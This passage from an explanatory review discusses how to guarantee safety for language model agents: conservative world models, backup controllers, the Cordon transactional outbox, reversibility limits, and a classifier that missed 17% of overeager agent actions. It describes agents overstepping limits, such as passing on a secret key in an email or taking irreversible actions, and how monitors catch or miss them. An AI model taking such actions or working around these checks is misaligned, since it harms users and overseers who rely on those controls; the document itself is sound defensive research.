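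Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model doesn't have to be complete. How much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the AI will work. The model can also be built cautiously, so that it allows for more outcomes than can really happen. Baheri and Wei's shield uses the same idea when it treats an untested action as harmful if harm is on the shield's list of possible results.

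This is a good reply for bounded systems such as the disk or a power grid, where engineers can list the relevant effects. It's much weaker for an assistant that writes to strangers. A conservative model would include a possible harmful reaction to almost any message, so the gatekeeper would block almost everything. A less conservative model would let the assistant work, but the guarantee would then depend on guesses about how people will react.

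The backup controller doesn't remove this difficulty. A monitor can detect that the world model is wrong when events don't match its predictions, but by then the backup may be unable to help. In the earlier example, if the other programs suddenly add 10 points instead of 4, a compressed copy at d = 80 takes the disk to 96, and the gatekeeper would detect the mistake too late for clean-up to work. With an email, any mistake that only shows up in the recipient's reaction is detected too late. The gatekeeper therefore needs either a reliable world model or an environment where its backup can undo the results of a bad one.

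### Limiting irreversible actions beforehand

A designer can often create a fallback by delaying the irreversible part of an action. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Cordon*, a system that treats a whole task as one transaction. Changes to files go into a temporary copy, which the agent sees as the real files. Emails and other outside effects wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks the whole task, then either applies the file changes and releases the outside effects or discards everything.

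Checking the whole task can reveal harm that isn't visible in any single call. In one example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal, but the message may pass on the key. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 workflows with problems of this kind, while a set of existing defences stopped it in 14. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the perfect score probably overstates how well Cordon would do elsewhere.

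Once an effect leaves the outbox, Cordon can record it or compensate for it but can't undo it. If a crash leaves it unclear how far a command got, Cordon flags the command for manual review. An outbox also can't help when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. For example, an agent negotiating a price must send its first offer before it can prepare the second.

A company can also set simpler limits, such as giving the agent no credentials that reach the backups, making deletions final only after 30 days, or requiring approval for payments above a small amount. *CoAgent* labels each tool whose effects can't be reversed and holds calls to it until the agents ahead of the caller have finished. *POLAR* (2026) scores how reversible each action is, so that a guard can treat temporary changes differently from permanent ones.

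Such limits matter because they affect how much lasting harm a filter's mistakes cause. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the real overeager actions in its test. If an independent backup could fully repair 95% of the actions the classifier misses, less than 1% of overeager actions would cause lasting harm, compared with 17% without a backup. The 95% is hypothetical, but any backup that usually works would greatly reduce lasting harm.

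A language model agent therefore has a fallback that can recover only in some domains. A coding agent meets all four requirements for anything it does inside a sandbox that takes full snapshots and keeps backups the agent can't reach. If the same agent has a production key and an email account, it doesn't meet them, however good its filter is. For actions that nobody can undo, the filter has to be right before they run, and the designer's best protection is to let the agent take as few of them as its work allows.
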